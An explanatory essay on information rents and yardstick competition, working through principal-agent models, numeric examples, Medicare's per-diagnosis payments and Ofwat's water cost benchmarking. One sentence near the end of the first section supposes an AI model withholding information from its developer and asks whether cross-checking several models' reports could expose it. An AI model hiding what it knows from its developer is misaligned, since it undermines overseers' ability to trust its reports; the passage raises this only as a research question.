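# Yardstick competition and correlated information as tools against information rents

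## Why private knowledge earns a rent

An information rent is a payment above true cost that someone obtains because the payer does not know the true cost. The idea comes from the economics of incentives, which studies dealings between a *principal*, who pays and sets the rules, and an *agent*, who does the work and is better informed. A defence ministry buying a ship is a principal, and so is a regulator that sets the price of water. Their agents, the shipyard and the water company, know more about their own costs than the principals do and have no particular reason to reveal them.

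A principal usually ends up paying extra when the agent wants something different and knows more than the principal does, as Laffont and Martimort (2001) explain in *The Theory of Incentives I*. An agent that shared the principal's aims would simply report its cost, and a principal that knew everything could write a contract paying exactly that cost. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) works out the classic case, in which a regulator sets prices and subsidies for a single firm and has only the firm's own report of its costs to go on. *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory* (Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues, 1987) calls such a firm an "informational monopoly", because it earns its rent from being the only one who knows its costs. A principal can try to weaken that monopoly by bringing in a second firm whose costs reveal something about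 the first firm's.

### Hidden information and hidden action

A firm can hide two things from the party that pays it: what the job has to cost, and how hard the firm chooses to work at reducing that cost. Economists call the first hidden information (or adverse selection) and the second hidden action (or moral hazard). Real firms usually hide both. If a builder's honest accounts show a cost of 100, the payer cannot tell from them whether the builder worked hard on difficult ground or made little effort on easy ground.

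The distinction matters because the obvious cure for one problem makes the other worse. Under a fixed price, the builder keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to save. But a price high enough for a builder on difficult ground gives a rent to a builder on easy ground. If the principal reimburses actual costs instead, the rent disappears, but so does any reason to economise. With only one firm, the best available contract is a compromise. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, describe a regulator who sees a firm's running cost but not how much the firm had to spend to reduce it. That regulator does best to let the less capable firm run at an inefficiently high cost, only so that a more capable firm has less to gain by posing as the less capable one.

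Yardstick competition mainly addresses hidden action. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes setting the price a firm receives by the costs of identical firms, so that the firm keeps what it saves by cutting its own costs. This requires the principal to observe costs after the fact. Full surplus extraction addresses hidden information and does not require the principal to observe costs. The principal instead asks agents for reports, and *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) shows how lotteries tied to the other agents' reports can extract the full surplus.

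### One contractor alone

In a simple example, a buyer hires a different contractor to build each of two sections of a project. Each finished section is worth 200 to the buyer. Each contractor's cost is either 60 or 100, with equal probability, and effort can't change it, so the example involves only hidden information. The contractor knows its cost before signing, while the buyer knows only the odds and never learns the cost, even afterwards. An agent's private information is called its *type*, so each contractor is either a low-cost type or a high-cost type. The two costs tend to go together, perhaps because both sections cross the same clay, and the probability q that they are equal is 0.8. We first consider one contractor alone.

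If the buyer could see the cost, it would pay 60 or 100 and keep 140 or 100, which averages 120. Since it can't, it might promise to pay whatever cost the contractor reports. The low-cost contractor then reports 100 and keeps the extra 40. This scheme is not *incentive compatible*, which requires that no agent expects to gain by misreporting its type.

The buyer must also get the agent to sign the contract, so the agent must expect at least what it would get by refusing, which is zero in the example. This is the *participation constraint*. An *interim* constraint applies when the agent knows only its own type, so it concerns what the agent expects on average. An *ex post* constraint must hold in every outcome. A contract that pays the contractor 10 above or 10 below its cost, depending on a coin toss, satisfies the interim constraint but violates the ex post one. With a single contractor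 and a flat price, the two constraints coincide because nothing uncertain remains once the contractor knows its cost. They differ when a payment depends on something the contractor has yet to learn, such as another contractor's report.

How much the government must pay for private information can depend heavily on which constraint applies. Armstrong and Sappington describe a corruptible official who may hold evidence that a firm's costs are low. If the official cares only about average income, the government can obtain the evidence for nothing by combining a high reward for producing it with a high penalty for claiming to have none. If the official must never end up with less than zero, the government cannot use the penalty and has to pay the official to report honestly.

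If the buyer offers 60, the low-cost contractor accepts and breaks even, while the high-cost contractor refuses. The buyer gains 140 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 70 on average. If it offers 100, both types accept and the buyer gains 100 for certain. A price in between attracts only the low-cost contractor, who would have accepted 60, and a price above 100 is more than either type needs. So the buyer offers 100. A low-cost contractor then keeps 40, and since contractors have low costs half the time, the average rent is 20. That is the difference between the 120 the buyer would gain on average if it could see costs and the 100 it does gain.

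The buyer might do better with a more complex scheme than a price, such as offering a menu, haggling or randomizing. But by the *revelation principle*, it doesn't have to check each possibility. It can replace any scheme with one in which it asks the contractor for its type and promises to carry out whatever that type would have done under the original scheme. If a type gained by lying in the new scheme, it would already have gained by imitating the other type in the old one. So the buyer loses nothing by considering only schemes in which contractors report honestly.

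Let x be the probability that the buyer goes ahead with the section after hearing a report of high cost. To sign, the high-cost contractor must receive 100x on average. A low-cost contractor posing as high-cost would collect the same 100x and spend only 60x, so the buyer has to leave it a rent of at least 40x for telling the truth. The buyer's average gain is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(140-40x)+\tfrac{1}{2}(100x)=70+30x$$

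which is largest at x = 1. The flat price of 100 is the best the buyer can do with this contractor alone.

The rent is 40x, so its size depends on how much business the buyer gives to the *high-cost* type, even though the low-cost type collects it. Laffont and Martimort derive the same result for a principal that can choose how much to buy. The low-cost agent's rent equals the difference in unit cost times the quantity the principal orders from the high-cost agent. A principal who wants to pay less rent must therefore buy less from high-cost suppliers, even when the trade would be worthwhile. In the example, doing so would leave the buyer worse off. But if the section were worth less than 140, the buyer would do better to offer 60 and go without the section half the time, even though a section worth between 100 and 140 is worth more than a high-cost supplier spends to build it.

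The figure of 140 has a general meaning. In Armstrong and Sappington's version of the Baron and Myerson model, the regulator sets the low-cost firm's price equal to its unit cost and gives the high-cost firm a price of

$$p_H=c_H+\frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}(1-\alpha)(c_H-c_L)$$

where c_L and c_H are the two possible unit costs, φ is the probability of low cost, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the regulator puts on the firm's profit compared with consumers' gains. For a buyer who cares nothing for the contractor's profit (α = 0), the example's numbers give 100 + 40 = 140. The principal behaves as if the expensive supplier cost 140, the extra 40 being the price of the temptation it creates for the cheap one. If α is 1 the extra term vanishes, because the regulator doesn't mind who ends up with the money. So a rent can do two kinds of harm. It moves money from buyer to seller, which some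 principals will care about more than others, and it leads principals to turn down trades that were worth making. With a section worth 200, only the first occurs.

The rent also depends on when the contract is signed. If the contractor signed before discovering its cost, the buyer could offer a flat 80, which the contractor would accept because 80 is its average cost. The contractor would gain 20 if its cost turned out low and lose 20 if it turned out high, and the buyer would keep the full 120. Laffont and Martimort show that this works generally for an agent that does not mind risk, provided that a court will enforce the contract even when the agent is losing money on it. If the contractor can walk away on learning that its cost is 100, the buyer faces the original problem again. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, made the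 more general point that whether an arrangement counts as efficient depends partly on the stage at which one judges the parties' welfare. From here on, contractors know their costs when they sign.

### What a second contractor adds

Bring back the other contractor. With q at 0.8, the probabilities of the four possible combinations are these:

| | Second contractor's cost is 60 | Second contractor's cost is 100 |
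|---|---|---|
| First contractor's cost is 60 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| First contractor's cost is 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each contractor is the only firm able to build its own section, as a water company is the only supplier in its region, so the contractors do not compete for the work. When firms do bid against each other, the buyer has more of them to draw from and a better chance of finding a cheap one, which Armstrong and Sappington call the sampling benefit of competition. That benefit is absent here, so anything the buyer gains from the second contractor comes through information.

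Suppose first that the costs are independent, so that q is 0.5, and that the buyer will learn the second contractor's cost. The buyer could offer the first contractor 100 for reporting a high cost, plus a bonus or penalty that depends on the second contractor's cost. But because the costs are independent, both types of first contractor put the chance that the second has a low cost at one half, so the bonus and penalty together have the same expected value for both. That value can't be negative, or the high-cost type won't sign. The low-cost type can therefore still expect to make at least 40 by lying, so learning the second contractor's cost doesn't help the buyer reduce the rent.

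At q = 0.8, a low-cost contractor thinks the chance of a low-cost neighbour is 0.8, while a high-cost contractor thinks it is 0.2. If a penalty applies when the neighbour turns out to be low-cost, the expected penalty is therefore four times as large for a low-cost contractor pretending to be high-cost as for one that really is high-cost.

Even an unreliable audit works in the same way. Armstrong and Sappington consider a regulator who receives an imprecise reading of a firm's cost after the firm reports that cost. A firm that claims high costs gets a generous payment if the reading agrees and a penalty if it does not. The regulator can set the two amounts so that a firm telling the truth just covers its costs while a low-cost firm that lies expects to lose money. This eliminates the entire rent as long as the reading carries some information. They then replace the audit with a report from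 a second firm whose costs are correlated with the first firm's, and the same argument applies.

In Laffont and Martimort's version of the condition, the method works unless two probabilities sum to exactly 1: the probability that the signal is low when the cost is low, and the probability that it is high when the cost is high. They sum to 1.6 in the example and would sum to 1 if the costs were independent. The buyer must also commit to the payments before it learns the neighbour's cost. If it makes its offer only after learning that cost, it can estimate the seller's cost more accurately, but it still has to choose between paying a rent and losing trade.

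The neighbour serves as a free but noisy audit of the first contractor. It is building its own section anyway, but its cost differs from the first contractor's one time in five. Unlike an auditor, it also has a cost of its own to hide. The buyer must therefore use each contractor's report to keep the other honest, and the two might prefer to lie together.

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, note that private information earns rents in most economic models, but that these rents can be fragile because they depend on the assumption that agents' information is independent. An arbitrarily small correlation is typically enough for a principal to remove all or virtually all of them. Taken literally, this would mean that almost no firm with a comparable neighbour earns an information rent. Firms evidently do earn them, so something in the assumptions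 must favour the principal too much.

Yardstick competition sets a firm's price or payment from the costs of comparable firms. Full surplus extraction pays each agent according to how its report fits the others' reports, so that every type's expected rent is zero. A developer of AI models can be in the buyer's position, because a model may have information that the developer lacks. Can the developer uncover what one model withholds by checking its reports against those of other models with the same information?

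## Paying a firm by its peers' costs

To set a fixed price that leaves a firm no rent, a regulator would have to know how low the firm's costs could go. Shleifer proposes basing the price instead on the costs of other firms that had the same opportunities to cut costs.

In the basic model, n firms supply n separate regions. Every region has the same demand, Q(p) units at a price of p, and every firm can bring its unit cost down to c by spending F(c) on, say, better pumps. The lower the unit cost, the more a firm must spend to reach it. The regulator knows neither Q nor F. It can, however, observe each firm's unit cost c_i and its spending F_i once the firm has chosen them. Before the firms choose, the regulator announces how it will set firm i's price p_i and a lump-sum transfer T_i:

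$$p_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}c_j,\qquad T_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}F_j$$

Firm i's price is the mean unit cost of the other firms, and its transfer is their mean spending. Nothing firm i does affects either.

### Why each firm chooses the efficient cost

Firm i's profit is its margin on the units it sells, plus the transfer, minus its spending on cost reduction:

$$(p_i-c_i)\,Q(p_i)+T_i-F(c_i)$$

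Since the other firms' choices determine p_i and T_i, firm i can raise its profit only by making its own total cost, c_iQ(p_i) + F(c_i), as small as possible. It keeps cutting until a further small cut would require as much extra spending as it saves in running costs:

$$-F'(c_i)=Q(p_i)$$

The left side is the extra spending per unit of cost reduction, and the right side is the number of units on which the firm saves. If all the firms choose the same unit cost c, each firm's price is also c, and the condition becomes −F′(c) = Q(c).

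A planner who knew both functions would choose the same unit cost. The planner would set the price equal to unit cost, so that customers bought every unit worth at least what it cost to make. A small cut in unit cost would then save money on Q(c) units, so the planner would keep cutting it until −F′(c) = Q(c). The firms therefore choose the efficient cost even though the regulator could not have calculated it. Each firm's profit is (c − c)Q(c) + F(c) − F(c), which is zero. Armstrong and Sappington add that this is the only equilibrium in which all firms behave alike.

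The regulator never learns F. As Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000) explain in *Yardstick competition*, a study for the Dutch economic policy bureau CPB, the firms still know more than the regulator but no longer earn a rent from that knowledge. This is possible because the firms all have the same private information, so each firm's costs show what the others could have achieved.

Suppose each region buys 100 units whatever the price, and a firm must spend F(c) = 5(20 − c)² to lower its unit cost from 20 to c. A small further cut in c saves money at a rate of 100 and requires extra spending at a rate of 10(20 − c). The two rates are equal at c = 10, where the firm has spent 500. Its total cost is then 1,000 + 500 = 1,500, compared with 2,000 if it had spent nothing on lowering its unit cost.

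When all the other firms have cut their unit cost to 10, the remaining firm receives a price of 10 and a transfer of 500. If it stops at 15, it saves 375 in spending but loses 5 on each of its 100 units, so it loses 125 overall. If it cuts its cost to 8, it earns 200 on its sales but spends 720 against the transfer of 500, so it loses 20. If it does nothing to cut its cost, it loses 500. The regulator has to be willing to let it lose that money, because a firm that expects a rescue has no reason to cut its costs.

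A fixed price of 20 with no transfer would also induce the firm to cut its cost to 10, but it would leave the firm a profit of 500. The yardstick price is effectively fixed for any one firm, but it falls as costs fall across the industry.

In this version, the regulator has to observe unit cost and cost-cutting expenditure separately. Canoy and colleagues note that if it can't pay a transfer, it can instead set the price at the other firms' average total cost. In the example, that price would be 15, each firm would still choose a unit cost of 10, and revenue would just cover the total cost of 1,500. But if demand responds to price, customers willing to pay more than 10 but less than 15 would go without.

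### Leaving the firm out of its own average

Excluding the firm's own cost from the average matters a good deal. Suppose there are two firms and the regulator sets the price at the mean of both their costs, while the transfer still equals the other firm's spending. When a firm cuts its unit cost by 1, its price falls by 0.5, so it gains only 50 on its 100 units. It stops cutting costs where 10(20 − c) = 50, at a unit cost of 15, having spent 125.

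| Payment rule | Unit cost chosen | Spending on cost reduction | Total paid to the firm | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement of the firm's own costs | 20 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Fixed price of 20, no transfer | 10 | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Price and transfer from the other firm | 10 | 500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Price from both firms' mean cost, transfer from the other firm | 15 | 125 | 1,625 | 0 |

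With the firm's own cost in the average, the public pays 125 more than it needs to. Neither firm profits from this, because the money covers running costs that the firms could have avoided. This excess shrinks as the number of firms grows, because each of n firms keeps (n − 1)/n of what it saves. With ten firms, each would stop cutting its cost at 11.

The regulator could restore the incentive by averaging the transfer in the same way. The firm would then keep half its savings and recover half its spending, so it would choose 10 again. But this works only for spending that appears in the accounts. Managers also reduce costs by working harder or having unpleasant conversations with suppliers, and no transfer reimburses them for that.

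Harada and Yamauchi (2014), in *Yardstick Competition and Franchise Bidding*, find the same halving in a model of this kind of effort. They compare Shleifer's rule with the rule used in Japanese regional transport, which includes a firm's own cost in the average. With two firms, a firm under Shleifer's rule makes the effort if its burden is less than the resulting cost reduction, while under the Japanese rule the burden must be less than half the reduction.

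Harada and Yamauchi also consider a regulator that has to rely on firms' reports of their own productivity. If the average includes a firm's own report, the firm does best to claim low productivity whatever the truth. If the average excludes it, the firm's profit doesn't depend on what it reports. They conclude that the firm will then tell the truth, but it is only indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so even a small outside reason to lie would be enough. Observed costs are therefore a much firmer basis for the scheme than reported ones.

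### When firms differ

Identical firms are hard to find, but Shleifer's scheme extends to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. Instead of taking a simple average, the regulator uses a regression to estimate how costs vary with circumstances such as terrain or customer density. It then pays each firm the cost predicted for its circumstances. The regulator should leave each firm out of the regression that sets its price, since otherwise the firm's own cost would influence that price and weaken its incentive to cut costs.

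Suppose half of the firms in the example work in hilly country, where the unit cost is 24 before any spending, and F(c) is 5(24 − c)². A hilly firm's efficient unit cost is 14, again with spending of 500. A regression that includes terrain predicts 14 for hilly firms and 10 for flat ones, so firms again choose efficient costs and earn no rent.

Now suppose the regulator leaves terrain out. With many firms of each kind, every firm receives a price of about 12. Flat firms make a profit of 200 and hilly firms lose 200, although each has done what it should. If the hilly firms can refuse to operate at a loss, the regulator has to raise the common price to 14. The flat firms then earn 400, as much as a single low-cost firm would earn by posing as a high-cost one. The comparison therefore removes rent only to the extent that the regulator knows why costs differ.

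Demand is fixed in this example, so a wrong price redistributes money without changing how hard firms try to cut costs. Where demand responds to price, a wrong price also changes how much a firm sells, and therefore how much it is worth spending to reduce unit cost. Armstrong and Sappington therefore list these results of a poor adjustment: hardship for some firms, large rents for others, and the wrong level of spending on cost reduction.

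Shleifer nevertheless thought that a yardstick with imperfect adjustments would probably do better than reimbursing each firm's costs. It does in the example, where the public pays each firm 1,900 with a common price of 14 and a transfer of 500. Reimbursement would cost 2,000 for each flat firm and 2,400 for each hilly one. This result depends on the size of the omitted difference. If the hills added more than 10 to unit costs instead of 4, paying every firm enough to keep the hilly ones in business would cost more than reimbursing them all.

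Adding more variables to the regression does not always help. The regulator should correct for regional wages, which a firm can't control, but not for an unusually large head office, which it can. If a firm can influence a variable, it can raise its own price, as a hospital might by reporting its patients as sicker than they are. Canoy and colleagues consider past investment especially difficult to handle. A company that built its network decades ago may have high running costs because of decisions its present managers inherited, and it is hard to work out how much of today's cost comes from those decisions.

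The cost differences that the regression doesn't explain reflect a mixture of inefficiency, luck and circumstances that the regulator overlooked. Every firm with high costs will blame the last two. Canoy and colleagues suggest making firms prove that a shock affected them alone. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the evidence, but a firm will produce evidence only of things that raised its costs, so it will keep the rent from any advantage the regulator overlooked.

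### Yardsticks, tournaments and shared risk

Yardstick competition differs from a tournament, although economists sometimes describe it as one. In a tournament, a contestant's pay depends only on its rank. Lazear and Rosen (1981) began a line of research on such prizes, which *Prizes and incentives* (Nalebuff and Stiglitz, 1983) developed further. In that paper's basic contest, two workers each receive a fixed salary, which is larger for the one with the higher output, whatever the margin. Each worker increases effort until the extra discomfort just balances the better chance of the larger salary.

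Under Shleifer's rule, each firm gains 100 for every unit by which it lowers its own cost, whether or not it beats the others. The rule also works when firms face no uncertainty, whereas a tournament needs some luck. If output depended on effort alone, two contestants working equally hard would each see that slightly more effort would win the whole prize, so each would want to work harder. Nalebuff and Stiglitz show that when luck plays only a small part, no equilibrium exists in which the contestants settle on the same definite level of effort.

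Relative performance evaluation is a broader idea than either scheme. The principal uses the results of an agent's peers to work out how difficult the conditions were, and adjusts the agent's pay accordingly. In the model of Nalebuff and Stiglitz, a worker's output is

$$\text{output}_i=\theta\mu_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where μ_i is effort, θ is a condition that affects everyone, such as the weather, and ε_i is luck peculiar to that worker. The employer sees only output. If θ never varies, one worker's output carries no information about another's effort, and the best contract ignores it. If θ does vary, the outputs of the group help to reveal it, much as the average mark in a large class shows how hard the examination was. When both θ and the individual luck follow the normal distribution, the average output contains everything the group's results can reveal about θ. Holmström proved similar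 results in 1982.

This matters most for agents who dislike risk. They demand extra pay for bearing it, so a principal who can remove some of the risk can pay less for the same incentive. Suppose a shared shock, such as a drought, adds an amount with variance 9 to every firm's unit cost, and each firm also has an independent shock with variance 1. Under a fixed price, the firm's margin has a variance of 10. If the price equals the cost of one other firm, the drought raises cost and price equally, so the margin depends only on the difference between the two firms' own shocks and has a variance of 2. If the price equals the average cost of many peers, their individual shocks average out, and the variance approaches 1.

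Without the drought, the same comparison adds risk. A fixed price would leave a variance of 1, and tying the price to one other firm's cost would double it, since the firm would bear the other firm's luck as well as its own. The regulator can also adjust the price for only part of the unexpected movement in the other firm's cost. With two firms, the share that minimises risk equals the correlation between their costs, which is 0.9 in the example with the drought and zero in the one without. In the drought example, a share of 0.9 leaves a variance of 1.9, only slightly lower than with full comparison.

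Uncertainty weakens Shleifer's result, but comparing firms is still useful. Armstrong and Sappington point out that his rule makes a firm bear its own costs in full, which exposes a risk-averse firm to too much risk. They cite Mookherjee's proof that, with risk-averse agents, the ideal outcome cannot be achieved unless the agents' uncertainty is perfectly correlated. But whenever there is some correlation, the best contract for one agent depends on how the others perform.

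### Quality

A firm that keeps whatever it saves can also save by providing a worse service. In the numerical example, a company that lowers its unit cost by 1 through slower repairs gains 100, the same as it would from better pumps, but without any investment. Its lower cost then reduces the price its peers receive, so the companies that kept up their standards lose money. Shleifer's result therefore requires a regulator that can specify the quality it pays for.

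If a court could verify quality, the regulator could set a standard. Canoy and colleagues concentrate on quality that customers notice but that nobody could easily prove. A regulator might survey a panel of users and reward the firm according to the results. It might also infer quality from sales, since a better service attracts more customers at a given price, but this is hard because incomes and tastes also affect demand. Where no measure is good enough, Canoy and colleagues follow Laffont and Tirole in recommending weaker incentives to cut costs, which largely means giving up the yardstick.

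Tangerås (2002), in *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*, observes that a hospital paid a fixed amount per patient has a reason to improve its care if better care attracts patients. He models two firms whose productivity depends partly on shared conditions and partly on their own circumstances. When the regulator deals with each firm alone, it allows a less productive firm some slack to deter a more productive one from imitating it, and the less productive firm also spends too little on quality. Comparing the two firms reduces the rent, so the regulator has less reason to distort the contract and can ask for both more effort and better quality.

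Tangerås reaches a less optimistic conclusion in his later article, *Yardstick Competition and Quality* (2009). He assumes that the regulator has a verifiable indicator of quality and can tie payments to it as well as to the difference between the firms' costs. Even so, spending on quality may rise or fall when the regulator introduces the comparison. The direction depends on the relative likelihood of the two firms' productivity levels, not on how far apart those levels are. A good measure of quality therefore protects against the crudest cost-cutting but does not guarantee that a yardstick will improve the service.

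### Spillovers and investment

In Shleifer's model, firms can't learn from one another. If they could, a firm that found a cheaper method would lower its peers' costs and so reduce its own price. Suppose two firms each face demand of 100 units, and each can take x off its own unit cost by spending 5x², which also takes 0.2x off the other's unit cost. Under a fixed price, each firm ignores the benefit to the other region, so it gains 100 per unit of reduction and chooses x = 10. Counting the benefit to both regions, the gain is 120 and the efficient choice is x = 12. Under the yardstick rule, each unit of reduction also lowers the firm's own price by 0.2, so it gains only 80 and chooses x = 8.

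A regulator that can't commit to a payment rule before firms invest faces a further difficulty. Dalen (1998), in *Yardstick Competition and Investment Incentives*, shows that comparing firms then encourages investment that benefits only the firm making it, but discourages investment that benefits the whole industry.

The two contractors from the earlier example show why. Suppose each has a cost of 100, but before any contract exists, the first can spend 15 on developing a method that has a one-in-two chance of reducing its own cost to 60. If the buyer cannot compare the contractors, it offers 100 for each section, as before. The first contractor then expects a rent of 20 from investing, which is more than the 15 it spends, so it invests.

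Now suppose the buyer learns the second contractor's cost before making its offer to the first. If the method works on both sections, the buyer can infer from a cost of 60 on the second section that the first will cost 60 too, and it offers only that. The first contractor could never recover its investment of 15, so it doesn't invest, even though investing would have saved 40 on average. Both costs stay at 100, and the buyer still pays 100 for each section, so it gains nothing from the extra information.

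If the method works only on the first section, the buyer can't tell from the second contractor's cost whether it succeeded. The buyer therefore has to offer 100, and the first contractor invests. In Dalen's model, comparison strengthens the incentive for this kind of investment. Canoy and colleagues explain that once comparison has removed the uncertainty about shared conditions, the regulator can let each firm keep more of what it saves. That makes an advantage only one firm has more valuable to it.

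Sobel (1999), in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition*, takes the objection further. If the regulator can make transfers without cost and does not mind who ends up with the money, a rent does no harm in itself. Yardstick competition then offers the regulator no benefit, but it may still discourage investment that would make efficient operation possible. Sobel shows that it can then be best to limit what the regulator can learn. A regulator that cares about consumers' bills has more to gain from comparing firms, but must weigh the lower rent against the investment it may lose.

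Some economists dispute that yardsticks are bad for investment. Canoy and colleagues object that the models of Dalen and Sobel leave out the pressure that comparison puts on complacent managers, and that regulators revise their schemes only from time to time, so a firm can keep its gains for a while. *Revenue cap vs yardstick competition*, a paper from the German research institute WIK, argues that a firm has better incentives to invest and innovate when its allowed revenue depends on other firms' costs than when it depends on its own. Lefouili (2015), in *Does competition spur innovation?*, likewise finds that more intense yardstick competition strengthens the incentive to invest in cost-reducing innovations. These arguments are most convincing for improvements that competitors can't copy and for regulators that keep to their rules. They don't cover cases where a firm pays for a discovery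 that immediately lowers every firm's costs.

Comparing firms can also reduce the harm done when a regulator cannot commit to future terms. A firm that reveals low costs this year may face a tougher price next year, so it has a reason to hide them (the ratchet effect). *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* (2003) finds that when firms' private information is correlated, a regulator can do as well with long-term contracts that it might later renegotiate as with contracts that it could never reopen. This holds even if there is a limit on what the regulator can make a firm pay, although a series of short-term contracts does not do as well under such a limit. A long-term contract does not protect a firm before it is signed, however, and the firms in Dalen's model invest before signing.

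## Yardstick regulation in practice

### Medicare's payment per diagnosis

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, used to reimburse hospitals for the cost of treating its patients. Tangerås notes that Medicare's spending grew about six times as fast as consumer prices. In 1983 the government replaced reimbursement with the Prospective Payment System, under which a hospital receives a flat amount for each admission, based on the national average cost of treating patients in the same diagnostic group.

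Medicare adjusts the rate for local wages and for whether the hospital is urban or rural. Apart from these adjustments, the payment for a patient depends almost entirely on other hospitals, because one hospital among thousands barely affects the national average. The hospital therefore keeps whatever it saves on a patient. It can also raise its revenue by admitting more patients, since nobody fixes the number of admissions.

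The average stay of a Medicare patient fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, according to a 1991 survey by Feinglass and Holloway that Tangerås cites. That period begins three years before the reform, so part of the fall may have had other causes. The part that the reform did cause is better evidence for fixed prices than for yardsticks. Medicare stopped reimbursing costs when it began to set prices from peers' costs, and any flat rate would have given hospitals the same reason to send patients home early. The comparison with peers determines how high the rate is and how quickly it falls. Measuring what the comparison saved would require following Medicare's rates over time and estimating what they would have been without it.

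Shorter stays may also overstate the saving. The last days in hospital usually cost less than the first, and Medicare did not extend flat rates to outpatient care until 2000, so until then a hospital could discharge a patient early and charge separately for the follow-up visits.

Critics feared that hospitals would discharge patients before they were well. Tangerås cites a 1987 study that found no sign of patients leaving hospital sicker than before, and the 1991 survey found little direct, generalisable evidence that quality had declined. These findings are mildly reassuring, but quality of care is hard to measure and a moderate decline could have escaped notice.

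Hospitals also decide which diagnosis to record, and a more serious one brings a higher rate. Suppose a hospital treats ten simple cases, nine costing $4,000 and one costing $6,000, and ten complicated cases costing $10,000 each. If all hospitals are alike, the rates are $4,200 and $10,000. By recording the $6,000 patient as complicated, the hospital collects an extra $5,800 without changing the treatment.

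If every hospital does the same, the average cost of a simple case falls to $4,000 and that of a complicated case to about $9,640, although no hospital has saved anything. When Medicare resets its rates to the new averages, it pays the hospitals $142,000 for the 20 patients, exactly what it paid before. The hospitals as a group therefore gain only until the reset. The yardstick corrects the general level of payment, but it penalises a hospital that still records its patients honestly, which now receives about $136,400 for work that costs it $142,000. Because relabelling patients can lower average costs within diagnostic groups, a fall in those averages is weak evidence of efficiency. The average stay of all patients taken together is better evidence, since relabelling can't change it.

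### Water in England and Wales

England and Wales have 16 regional water companies, each with a monopoly in its area. Every five years the economic regulator, Ofwat, decides how much revenue each company may collect. A company that rejects the decision can have the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) redo it. According to the appendices in the CMA's *Final decision volume 6*, Ofwat compares all the companies, allows for the differences between them, and estimates what an efficient company would need in each area.

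Comparison matters most for base costs, the routine costs of running and maintaining the system. Ofwat's *Econometric base cost models for PR24* (2023) proposed statistical models of these costs for water supply, sewerage, sludge and customer service, for use in the 2024 price review (PR24). Ofwat published the models early, partly so that companies could prepare claims that the models misjudged their costs. Ofwat also uses models for some improvement projects, such as removing phosphorus from wastewater, but examines a project individually when it has no good comparison.

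The CMA's *Base Costs Modelling* (2025), a working paper from its latest review of Ofwat's decisions, describes how the CMA builds such a model. The CMA first lists the factors that should affect costs: the size of the network, the prices of labour and energy, and physical conditions such as population density and how high water must be pumped. Where several measures are nearly duplicates, it merges them into an index. It then uses a procedure called LASSO to discard variables that add little to predictive accuracy, and estimates the effects of the rest with an ordinary regression.

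The model predicts what a typical company would spend in each area. A company's efficiency score is its actual cost divided by its predicted cost. The regulator sets allowances using the score of the company at the upper quartile, three quarters of the way from the least to the most efficient. If that company spends 95% of its predicted cost, every company receives 95% of its own predicted cost. This is stricter than Shleifer's average. Using the lowest score would be stricter still, but the company with that score may have been lucky or may have advantages that the model does not include.

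The CMA used yearly data from 2011/12 to 2023/24, giving about 200 observations across 16 companies. But hills and coastlines hardly change in 13 years, so the data still contain only about 16 separate examples of how geography affects costs. A company's own past costs also affect its predicted costs, which Shleifer's rule would not allow, though with this many companies the effect on incentives should be small.

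### Disputes over the adjustments

In December 2024 Ofwat allowed the industry £104 billion for 2025 to 2030, compared with £62 billion for the previous five years. Allowances were 7% below companies' requests, according to Ofwat's *Expenditure allowances* (2025), and the gap ranged from 2% to 17% among the five companies that went to the CMA. Those five asked for £2.7 billion of revenue on top of the £26.6 billion Ofwat had given them, arguing, among other things, that Ofwat's models did not represent their costs.

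The most consequential flaw the CMA found in Ofwat's models was that they left out energy prices, which rose sharply in the early 2020s. This omission favoured the companies. Suppose a model predicts a cost of 100 and the upper-quartile company spends 90, so the regulator cuts everyone's allowance by 10%. If higher energy prices then add 8 to every company's costs but the model still predicts 100, the upper-quartile company spends 98 and the cut shrinks to 2%. When energy prices fall again, companies receive 98 for work that an efficient company can do for 90.

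With energy prices included, the working paper's allowances for the modelled costs were 7.1% lower than Ofwat's across the industry and 4.8% lower for the five companies. Ofwat supported the change in its *Response to Base Cost Modelling Working Paper*. Water UK, the companies' trade body, warned in its *Response to Working Paper* that companies would replace fewer mains and that leaks and interruptions would increase.

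Adjusting for regional wages was harder. In *Expenditure allowances cost adjustment claims*, Ofwat rejected a claim for higher wages because population density, already in the models, explained wage differences well enough. The CMA still included construction wages in its water model, though its main wastewater model has no wage term. In the water model, it estimated that 10% higher wages go with about 3% higher costs, but the standard error was two thirds as large as the estimate. Within the usual range of two standard errors either way, a company in a region with 10% higher wages might need anywhere from slightly less money than others to nearly 7% more.

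South East Water and others also claimed that they had to run small treatment works, which cost more per unit of water. To test this, the CMA took the costs that its model of water collection and treatment had failed to explain and checked whether they varied with the size of the works. It estimated these effects on five-year costs:

| Company | Estimated adjustment (£m) | Adjustment made (£m) |
|---|---|---|
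| Anglian | −18.0 | 0 |
| Northumbrian | −27.5 | 0 |
| South East | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Southern | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Wessex | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Total | 13.0 | 58.5 |

The CMA raised the allowances of companies with small works but did not reduce those of companies with large ones. Customers of the five companies therefore pay £45.5 million more than if it had done both. When firms have to prove their own disadvantages, as Canoy and colleagues proposed, they can choose not to disclose their advantages. Here the companies kept the benefit of their advantages even though the CMA had estimated them itself. The estimates were also fragile, as the CMA found no statistically significant effect when it used its model of total water costs or a different measure of the size of the works.

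In an earlier version of the CMA's models, small changes in the data, or even the order in which the code listed the variables, could change which variables the procedure selected and how much money companies received. The CMA changed the algorithm and tested the new version on thousands of random resamplings of the data. The results are now more stable, but the model could still omit something important.

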